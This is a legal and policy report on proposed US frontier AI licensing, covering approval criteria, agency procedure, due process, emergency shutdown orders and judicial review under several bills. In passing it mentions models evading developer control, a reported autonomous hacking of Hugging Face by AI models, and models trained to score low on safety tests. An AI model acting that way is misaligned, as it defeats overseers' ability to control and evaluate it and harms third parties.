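# Agency Discretion, Due Process and Judicial Review in US Frontier AI Licensing

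## What a frontier AI license decision is and the law that governs it

A frontier AI license is permission that a developer must get from a government agency before training or releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several bills in Congress define these models by the computing power used to train them. As of early December 2026, no US statute requires such a license, but the pending MONITOR Act would. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.

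Refusing a license could strand a very large investment, and mistakenly approving one could contribute to a catastrophe if supporters of licensing are right about the dangers. Somebody will probably sue either way. The outcome will depend a good deal on the criterion the agency must apply and the procedure it must follow, both of which Congress sets in the statute.

### Permission before the act

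Unlike other kinds of regulation, a licensing requirement makes it unlawful to train or release a model without a license, however harmless the model turns out to be. A developer that must register tells the agency who it is and what it is building, and can then proceed without approval. In an audit, an outside examiner checks the developer's safety practices. A bad report may lead to penalties, but the developer does not have to wait for a good one before proceeding. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, which Trahan has since revised, relied mostly on tools like these. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes its tiers of reports, published safety frameworks, registration and annual independent audits.

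A shutdown order also stops a model, but the government has to initiate it and needs a reason to do so. Under that July version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Liability comes last, when a court makes the developer pay for harm that has already happened. Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) traces support for licensing to the worry that some harms might be so severe that a remedy afterwards is not much use.

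When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a shutdown power leaves it on the market, while a licensing statute can keep it off, and the developer bears the burden of the delay. The wording of the criterion therefore matters much more in a licensing statute than in a registration scheme, where the agency has little to refuse.

Congress could require a license at more than one stage of making a frontier model. Smith divides the process into assembling a large computing cluster, training the model and deploying it, and says a statute could require one license for the whole process or a separate one for each stage. In Smith's illustration of separate licenses, Microsoft would need one for the data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. A statute could also license deployment alone but refuse the license to a developer that had trained the model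 insecurely. The weakness of that last design is that a foreign government can steal a model during training, before the developer has applied for a license. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* divides the process in nearly the same way, into hardware, creation and dissemination, and says a comprehensive regime would probably need substantial new legislation.

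Federal law will probably treat the permission as a license even if a bill calls it an "approval" or "clearance". The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them, defines "license" broadly. Section 551(8) of title 5 of the US Code, which the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page reproduces, covers any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". Registration works as a license if the agency may refuse to register a developer and only registered developers may operate, but not if developers merely have to file a form.

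Section 551(9) defines "licensing" as the agency's process for granting, renewing, denying, suspending, revoking, limiting or attaching conditions to a license. An agency is therefore licensing when it lets a developer release a model only to vetted customers.

### From the statute to the courtroom

A federal agency can license an activity only if Congress gives it that power by statute. The statute ordinarily names the activity that needs a license and the agency that grants it, states a criterion for the decision, and may add a hearing or a deadline. Courts use the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to others, to decide how much of the criterion Congress must supply itself.

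The agency then usually fills in the detail by rule. The APA defines a rule as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, and rulemaking as the process of making, amending or repealing one. An agency must generally give the public notice and a chance to comment before it makes a substantive rule (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A frontier AI agency might use a rule to list the tests that every license application must report.

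The developer then submits an application with its test results, security plan and account of the model's safeguards. The evaluator could be the agency's own staff or an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to assess developers. Developing either capacity would take time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a federal framework that would rely on the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It points out that such an evaluation requirement binds only to the extent that the center has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The application, the evaluators' reports and the other materials before the agency when it decides make up the administrative record. A court will normally review only this record, so it deserves an applicant's attention from the first day.

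The decision on the application is an adjudication, even if no judge or court is involved. The APA defines "adjudication" as the process of forming an order, and an "order" as an agency's final disposition of any matter other than rulemaking. Congress added the words "but including licensing" to the definition of an order to remove doubt. As a working distinction, Harrington and Sheffner (2021) write in *Informal Administrative Adjudication* that adjudication settles the position of particular parties on particular facts, while rulemaking looks forward and affects broad classes of people.

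Two Denver tax cases show why it matters whether a decision is a general rule or a judgment about particular parties. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged certain landowners a special tax without letting them speak at a hearing, and the Supreme Court found a breach of due process. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co.* (1915), state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city, also without a hearing, and the Court found no violation. The landowners in the first case were few, and the city had singled them out on individual grounds. The distinction is somewhat harder to apply to frontier AI, because the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories, and a "general" rule for five companies can feel a lot like five individual decisions. It would probably still count as a rule. Harrington and Sheffner cite *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus*,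 in which a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency issue a regulation that applied to only one company without a trial-type hearing, because many other people had an interest in the outcome.

A disappointed applicant may be able to request reconsideration or appeal to a board or the agency's head. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), courts cannot require an applicant to appeal within the agency before suing under the APA unless a statute or agency rule requires it.

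The APA generally allows suits only against final agency action, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. A license denial qualifies easily, since the statutory definition of "agency action" names both a license and its denial. The definition also includes a failure to act, so an agency cannot avoid judicial review merely by never replying. A staff email asking for more tests would normally be too early to challenge.

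A bank charter dispute went through this whole process half a century ago. Judge Bryan recounts in *Pitts v. Camp* that F. W. Pitts and others applied in August 1967 to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who charters national banks, denied the application in April 1968 and again, after reconsidering it, in July 1969. Nobody disputed that the application met the statute's essential requirements. The Comptroller's reason was essentially one line in a letter, "we were unable to reach a favorable conclusion as to the need factor". The applicants sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) that the trial court must judge the denial on the existing record, with further explanation from the Comptroller if necessary, and must not hold a fresh hearing. The ruling came more than five and a half years after the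 application. A bank can perhaps wait that long, but a frontier model would have lost most of its commercial value well before then.

### Which law supplies the procedure

An applicant for a frontier AI license might not get a trial-like hearing. The APA provides for one, called formal adjudication, with an independent administrative law judge, evidence, cross-examination and written findings. But those procedures apply only if another statute invokes them, typically by requiring a hearing "on the record". Harrington and Sheffner report that the vast majority of federal adjudications are informal, meaning that they fall outside this model.

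The APA requires very little procedure for informal adjudication. The agency must finish within a reasonable time. If it denies a request, it must promptly say so and, in most cases, briefly state its grounds. Parties have no general right to answer unfavorable evidence. Courts can enforce only the procedures that the APA, another statute, the agency's own rules or the Constitution requires, and cannot add others because they consider them fair.

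An applicant's procedural rights will therefore come mainly from the licensing statute. In that statute, Congress can require a full hearing or give applicants the right to see and answer the evaluators' findings. It can also cut back the APA's defaults if it does so expressly.

The Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment guarantees minimum procedures, but only when the government deprives someone of life, liberty or property. A license that a company already holds can count as property. It is harder to show that a license it has only applied for is property, because the Supreme Court requires a legitimate claim of entitlement, not just a unilateral expectation. A first-time applicant for a frontier AI license therefore cannot assume that the clause applies.

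### The applicant and its denial letter

Suppose a developer that has never held a license (the applicant) trains a new model and applies for permission to release it. The model's test results are good but partly ambiguous. On a cyberattack test, it scores below the level that worries the evaluators in a plain setup, but above that level when they give it software tools and more time to work. The safeguards block almost every request about dangerous biology, but after several days one group of testers extracts part of a laboratory procedure. The experts who read it disagree about whether it adds anything to a good textbook.

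The agency denies the application in a short letter stating that the model's safeguards are inadequate. The letter does not identify the test that decided the matter or describe safeguards that would have been enough.

### Four ways to write the criterion

Whether that letter is a good answer depends on the question that Congress told the agency to ask. Four wordings cover most of the range. The agency must grant the license if it finds that:

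- (A) release "serves the public interest";
- (B) there is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" against catastrophic risk;
- (C) the anticipated benefits of release outweigh its catastrophic risk; or
- (D) the model stays below stated scores on named tests.

Under the public-interest wording (A), weak safeguards are relevant, but so might be competition, jobs, national security or the price of electricity, and the applicant could hardly have known which of these to address. The adequate-protection wording (B) narrows the subject to safety, which the letter addresses, but the agency does not explain how much protection is adequate. Under the balancing test (C), the letter is deficient because the agency says nothing about benefits and so cannot have weighed risk against them, at least not on paper. Under the fixed test (D), the letter is irrelevant because safeguards matter only so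 far as they change the scores. The main dispute will be over whether the cyberattack score means the one from the plain setup or the one with the added tools.

The adequate-protection and balancing wordings both use the term "catastrophic risk", which can be made more precise than it sounds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US bills define it by high thresholds, more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also includes infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm. Such thresholds establish how severe an outcome must be, but not how likely it must be before the agency may refuse a license, which is the only issue in dispute in the applicant's case.

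The choice between the wordings is hard because an open standard is more adaptable than a fixed test but less predictable. If the next generation of models brings a danger that Congress did not foresee, an agency applying the public-interest or adequate-protection wording can address it without waiting for an amendment. However, a developer has to commit money to training before it can know what the agency will require, and two similar applicants may get different decisions. With a fixed test, the developer can run the test itself and know the result before it files.

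But fixed tests go out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised this objection to regulation that identifies powerful models by fixed characteristics such as training compute, noting that capabilities and risks increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. The applicant's two cyberattack scores are a small example of this problem. A fixed test may also pass a model with dangers it does not measure, or block one whose high score no longer indicates much danger because defenses have improved. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train models to score low, which would not necessarily make them safe.

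### What the applicant could argue in court

Section 706 of the APA lists the grounds on which a court may set aside an agency's decision. With some help from the Constitution, they give the applicant these arguments against the denial:

- Congress gave the agency so little direction that the grant of power is itself unconstitutional.
- The agency misread the criterion, a question that courts have decided for themselves, without deferring to the agency, since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).
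- Nobody in the applicant's position could have found out beforehand what the law demanded.
- The agency left out a step that the APA, the licensing statute or its own rules require.
- The procedure was too thin to satisfy the Due Process Clause, even if the agency followed every statute to the letter.
- The agency did not reason its way from the evidence in the record to the result.

If the agency had sent no letter, the applicant could have asked the court to compel a decision that the agency had unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. If the agency had granted the license, a competitor or a member of the public might have sued instead, but they would first have had to show a concrete injury of their own.

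## Criteria, hearings and appeals in the proposed US schemes

Two kinds of scheme were circulating in Washington in early December 2026. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would have the government check a frontier model before release. A draft from the AI company Anthropic, the AI Kill Switch Act and section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model it considers dangerous. Section 8 does not create a licensing scheme, but it sets out its procedure and timing in detail, so it gives a good idea of what a developer would go through.

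In the table, "unreported" means that the sponsors' statements and news reports named below give no detail on a point, though the bill itself may have a rule on it.

| Scheme | Criterion | Who tests and who decides | Hearing, burden of proof and route to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Approval before release; the test for approval is unreported | Independent verification organizations test; a new Commerce Department regulator runs the scheme | Unreported |
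| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (late 2026) | Government safety standards, plus a power to block unacceptably dangerous models | Government evaluators test; the Secretary of Commerce can block release | Sponsors promise "due process"; details unreported |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July 2026) | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an Under Secretary | Hearing on request; the Secretary must show "adequate evidence"; D.C. district court after a final order |
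| FRONTIER Act, revised (late 2026) | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations test; a new Commerce Department regulator runs the scheme | Unreported |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Foreseeable, imminent risk of large harm from three listed causes | Private evaluators test; the government can block | Unreported |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Capability to cause "catastrophic harm" | The Department of Homeland Security | Unreported |
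| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Safety criteria of a federal testing program | The Department of Energy | Unreported |

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In his news release, he promised "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues report that a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the evaluations regime and that independent verification organizations would assess the models. They say the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

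Schiff (2026) had given some of his reasons in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves, with bad results, and should not repeat the mistake. He liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

That explains the independent verifiers, but Hashim and colleagues do not report the criterion a model must meet to win approval. If the statute required approval but left the regulator to decide when to give it, the applicant with two conflicting cyberattack scores would face a question at least as open as the one under the public-interest wording (A). If the verifiers had to check the model against named tests, the dispute would be over which of the two scores counts, much as it would be under the fixed test (D).

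Procedure is a similar story. Unless the statute requires a hearing on the record, the applicant gets the APA's minimum for informal adjudication, and the one-line letter about inadequate safeguards might be all the explanation it receives before it sues. It would also want a right to see and answer the verifier's report, because a private body's bad report could decide the case in practice. (Whether Congress may give a private body that much influence is a constitutional question of its own.)

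The SAFE AI Act would rely more on the government's own staff. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, could also require a company to keep its models' capability growth within set bounds. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development.

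So an applicant could be refused either for missing a standard or because the Secretary considers the model too dangerous. If the standards define how much danger is acceptable, an applicant whose model meets them has a strong claim to release it. But if the Secretary's power exists to catch dangers that the standards missed, the applicant could meet them and still be refused, and would have to guess what "unacceptable" means.

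The sponsors give reasons for both fixed rules and flexibility. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy praised the bill for giving companies "clear rules", while Jacobs described it as "built to adapt as the technology changes". The release promises due process but does not describe a hearing, a burden of proof or an appeal. Beyer said that the sponsors were still seeking input on the text, so there is time to add them.

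Hashim and colleagues object mainly to the timing of this bill, which they otherwise consider the strongest of the three. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could probably stop the applicant's model only by treating it as an emergency. Jacobs says the emergency authority is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and it would be hard to say that about a model with good but partly ambiguous test results.

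Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the emergency authority. It argues that the federal and California proposals of that November week assume somebody can recognize an imminent catastrophe, and leave open what evidence would trigger a shutdown. The objection seems fair, though a statute could answer it with a definition. The definition in the FRONTIER Act shows that this is harder than it sounds.

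An older Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would put the Department of Energy in charge. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) records that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. The department would have 90 days to start a testing program, and developers that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on putting an advanced system into interstate commerce until it meets the bill's safety criteria. Evaluators would examine the system's training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and try to make it fail.

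The bill's purposes clause is mostly about gathering evidence for Congress, although the testing requirement sounds like a license with a pass mark. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the bill calls for a plan to Congress within 360 days that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. In its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from superhuman AI, welcomes that deadline as pressure for a permanent framework. The order of events is awkward for developers, who would have to satisfy the testing program before Congress had seen the data and decided what a permanent licensing criterion should be.

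Proposals to license advanced AI go back a few years. New York's Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, a 2023 state bill, would have required licenses for high-risk advanced systems. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model federal bill under which a new agency would issue permits for the models of most concern. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. None of these proposals became law. The three main bills of late 2026 would also put their regulator in the Commerce Department.

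### Two criteria in the FRONTIER Act

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill has one criterion for judging a developer's safety measures and another for stopping a model.

For safety measures, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. This definition is close to the balancing test (C).

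Probability and magnitude together suggest a comparison of expected values. If a model has probability $p_b$ of bringing benefits worth $B$, and probability $p_c$ of causing a catastrophe that costs $C$, then the mitigation is acceptable when

$$p_b B > p_c C.$$

Suppose the expected benefits are $5 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A model with a 1 in 250 chance of causing it would pass, because the expected loss is $4 billion. Many people would find that alarming. An evaluator who wanted to give the worst outcomes extra weight could point out that the definition only requires taking probability and magnitude "into consideration" and sets no formula. It also sets no exchange rate between lives and dollars, which an evaluator would need because the bill measures catastrophe in both.

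The definition governs private verifiers, and no agency official applies it when a developer wants to release a model. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, may license an independent verification organization only after finding that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels. The organization then assesses developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. If models it verified turn out to fall short, the Under Secretary must revoke its license. Revocation is not required if the organization had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make, so a cautious verifier will recommend many fixes.

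To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and benefits play no part in that definition. The starting point is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

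- helps to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. Whether the applicant's model poses a biological risk under the bill could depend on how the experts' disagreement over the extracted laboratory procedure is resolved.

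The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so on a literal reading, almost any model that poses a catastrophic risk already poses an imminent one. A court might well require more urgency, since the heading of section 8 is about emergencies. The bill also sets no minimum probability, apart from whatever "foreseeable and material" implies.

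Other critics have made the opposite complaint, that the power is too narrow. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, and three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. The Secretary could issue an emergency order over such an incident only if he or she also found a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

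### The first 45 days of an emergency order

The Secretary makes the decision personally. The law requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary, who has the technical staff, but the Secretary can decide against the Under Secretary's advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also criticizes how the Under Secretary is chosen. The Secretary appoints this official directly, while the President nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The post attributes the difference to the choice of title, because an earlier draft gave most of the duties to the director of CAISI, whom the Secretary also appointed.

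The emergency process starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, without a technical assessment. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the danger is too imminent to allow it. In that case, the developer gets a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

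The order must contain more detail than the applicant's denial letter did. The Secretary must describe with "reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create the risk, state a preliminary basis for the order, list the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. A bare statement that safeguards are inadequate would meet almost none of these requirements. The applicant would at least learn from a compliant order whether the problem was the cyberattack score or the laboratory procedure.

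From the day of service, counted here as day 0, the FRONTIER Act has these deadlines:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the request arrived on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order |
| About 135 | A final order issued just before day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |
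| About 225 | A full first renewal lapses, unless the Secretary renews again |

A developer has good reason to request a hearing early. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request, and the provisional order lapses 7 days after the decision if that comes before day 45. A developer that makes the request on day 0 should therefore be free of the order, or have a final order to challenge in court, by day 37.

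The Secretary also has a reason to act on time. If a developer requests a hearing on time, the Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding on the request and while a provisional order is still in effect. If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order expires without a final order to replace it. The Secretary cannot then issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

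At the hearing, the Secretary must demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This is much better for the developer than an ordinary license application, in which the developer usually has to make the case. The developer also gets all the information on which the Secretary relied, and section 8 makes no exception for classified material. But the bill does not define "adequate evidence." The phrase sounds like a lower standard than "more likely than not," and the applicant's higher cyberattack score alone might meet it.

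The hearing also has fewer safeguards than a court hearing. The Secretary may designate the hearing officer, and section 8 does not require that officer to be independent of the people who prepared the order. The section has no provision on witnesses or cross-examination. Because it does not call for a hearing "on the record", the APA's formal procedures probably would not apply.

A final order requires a full written finding that gives its factual basis and the principal reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging this kind of risk, a technical assessment that applies them must come first. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so the Secretary can avoid the assessment by publishing none, which creates an incentive not to publish.

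A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal. The developer has no right to a new hearing at renewal, so the Secretary does not have to meet the burden of proof again. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if its stated criteria have been met or if the danger would no longer be imminent, but section 8 does not assign a burden of proof on that question.

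### The wait for a court

Courts cannot hear an ordinary legal challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The bill provides that a provisional order is not final agency action, and separately removes the courts' jurisdiction over it. Even a developer certain that the Secretary had misread the definition of catastrophic risk, or had no evidence, would have to wait up to 45 days to bring that challenge.

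Courts may review the lawfulness of a provisional order only after a final order has issued, and no final order issues if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days on weak evidence without any court ever examining the statutory grounds. For a frontier model, 45 days might cover most of its lead over a competitor.

Section 8 is the exclusive means for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action that does not comply with the section is unenforceable, and the developer may sue over it. A developer could therefore argue that this right to sue covers a defective provisional order. The argument would probably fail, because the clause that removes jurisdiction over provisional orders makes an exception only for constitutional claims. The right to sue would be more useful against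 an official who tried to block a model for the same reason without using section 8.

Even the constitutional exception is narrower than it looks. It preserves claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue immediately that Congress had no right to delay judicial review in this way. It is less clear that the exception covers a complaint that the Secretary applied a valid law unfairly in a particular case. Courts are usually reluctant to read a statute as closing off constitutional claims, so the developer would have a decent chance of having that complaint heard.

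Ignoring the order and contesting it later would be very risky for a developer. The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so 45 days of defiance could cost up to $450 million. Willful violations carry up to 10 years in prison. If the government sues to enforce a final order, the developer cannot contest the order's validity as a defense.

After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as it can, but has no deadline for judgment. It may set the order aside only if the order is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", the APA's usual test. Either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the judgment.

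The order remains in force during the lawsuit unless the court pauses it, and the bill makes that difficult. Courts often grant a temporary stay when a party is likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Section 8, however, applies the same test to a stay as to setting the order aside. Read literally, this means the judge would have to find the order unlawful before pausing it, and by then a pause would be of little use. This could matter more to the applicant than the 45 days, because a final order issued just before day 45 runs to about day 135, and a lawsuit could easily take that long.

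### What the revised FRONTIER Act changed

Obernolte led the July version with Trahan but is not on her revised bill, although she has said they are still talking. The clearest change is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, Hashim and colleagues report. The July text barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The change may lose the bill some support. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the July version for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

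The revised bill has the least prescriptive criterion of the three main proposals. It would let the government block dangerous models and would keep evaluations by independent verification organizations, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and others had requested nearly the opposite: mandatory standards set by the government, not AI companies (ARI, 2026). Hashim and colleagues do not report whether the revised bill keeps section 8's deadlines and limits on judicial review, which would matter to a developer at least as much as the lack of binding standards.

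### Narrower and wider grounds for stopping a model

Anthropic's draft would give the government less discretion than section 8. Politico obtained the confidential text in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account. The government could stop a model's release or use only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

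The numbers match the FRONTIER Act's, but the list of causes is shorter. As Politico describes it, the list would not cover a model that gave expert help with a chemical or nuclear weapon unless a listed cause was also present. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they evaluate, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the department about an imminent risk.

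An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies" and said the company had been advocating for them since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An "only if" clause could have that effect, since it removes any other power the government might have used. But the July FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this clause, which makes section 8 the exclusive way to act against an imminent catastrophic risk.

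Senators were working on their own blocking proposals in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a negotiators' draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported a separate shutdown bill from Senator Kennedy and senators' doubts that any of the pending bills would advance. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

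The AI Kill Switch Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July 2026, has a much wider trigger. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could act against systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could restrict a risky model or shut it down. The bill's sponsors were responding to an incident in which OpenAI's models autonomously hacked the AI startup Hugging Face.

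If the trigger is capability, the department would not have to show that harm was likely or imminent. The applicant could then face action over a model that might not lead to action under section 8. The higher of the model's two cyberattack scores is evidence of capability, however good its safeguards are.

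## Release approval without a licensing statute

Since June 2026, federal officials have had a role in the release of frontier models, although no licensing statute exists. A developer that objects must first identify what it would be suing over.

### The order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier draft in May, partly because of its longer review window, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

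The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners; and
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days run before release to the partners, not to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage can last, so the wait for public release could be much longer than a month.

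Formally, a developer can ignore this process. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose model the agencies kept for 45 days could not base a lawsuit on the order's 30-day limit.

The applicant with the ambiguous test results would not know whether its model was covered. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the laboratory procedure that testers extracted would not make the model covered. Its higher cyberattack score might, but the threshold is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

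The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw both from public access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter that set off the confrontation. Axios described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could reach other laboratories. The power to impose export controls is separate from the order, so the promise in section 3(c) did not protect Anthropic.

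Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. According to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

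In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, Adam Conner argues that the President now does what a licensing agency does: he determines the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner thinks no developer could treat a government request as optional after the export controls on Anthropic. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licensing regime and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he worries that officials could abuse this power by secretly demanding changes to a model's content, or by giving one political party early access and refusing it to the other.

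The green light is good evidence for Conner's argument, since a company does not normally need one for a launch it is free to make. The evidence that OpenAI acted under threat is more circumstantial. OpenAI described the preview as part of its ongoing engagement with the government, and Conner infers the pressure from what had just happened to Anthropic. In June, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had raised the possibility that officials would use early access to impose "soft mandates".

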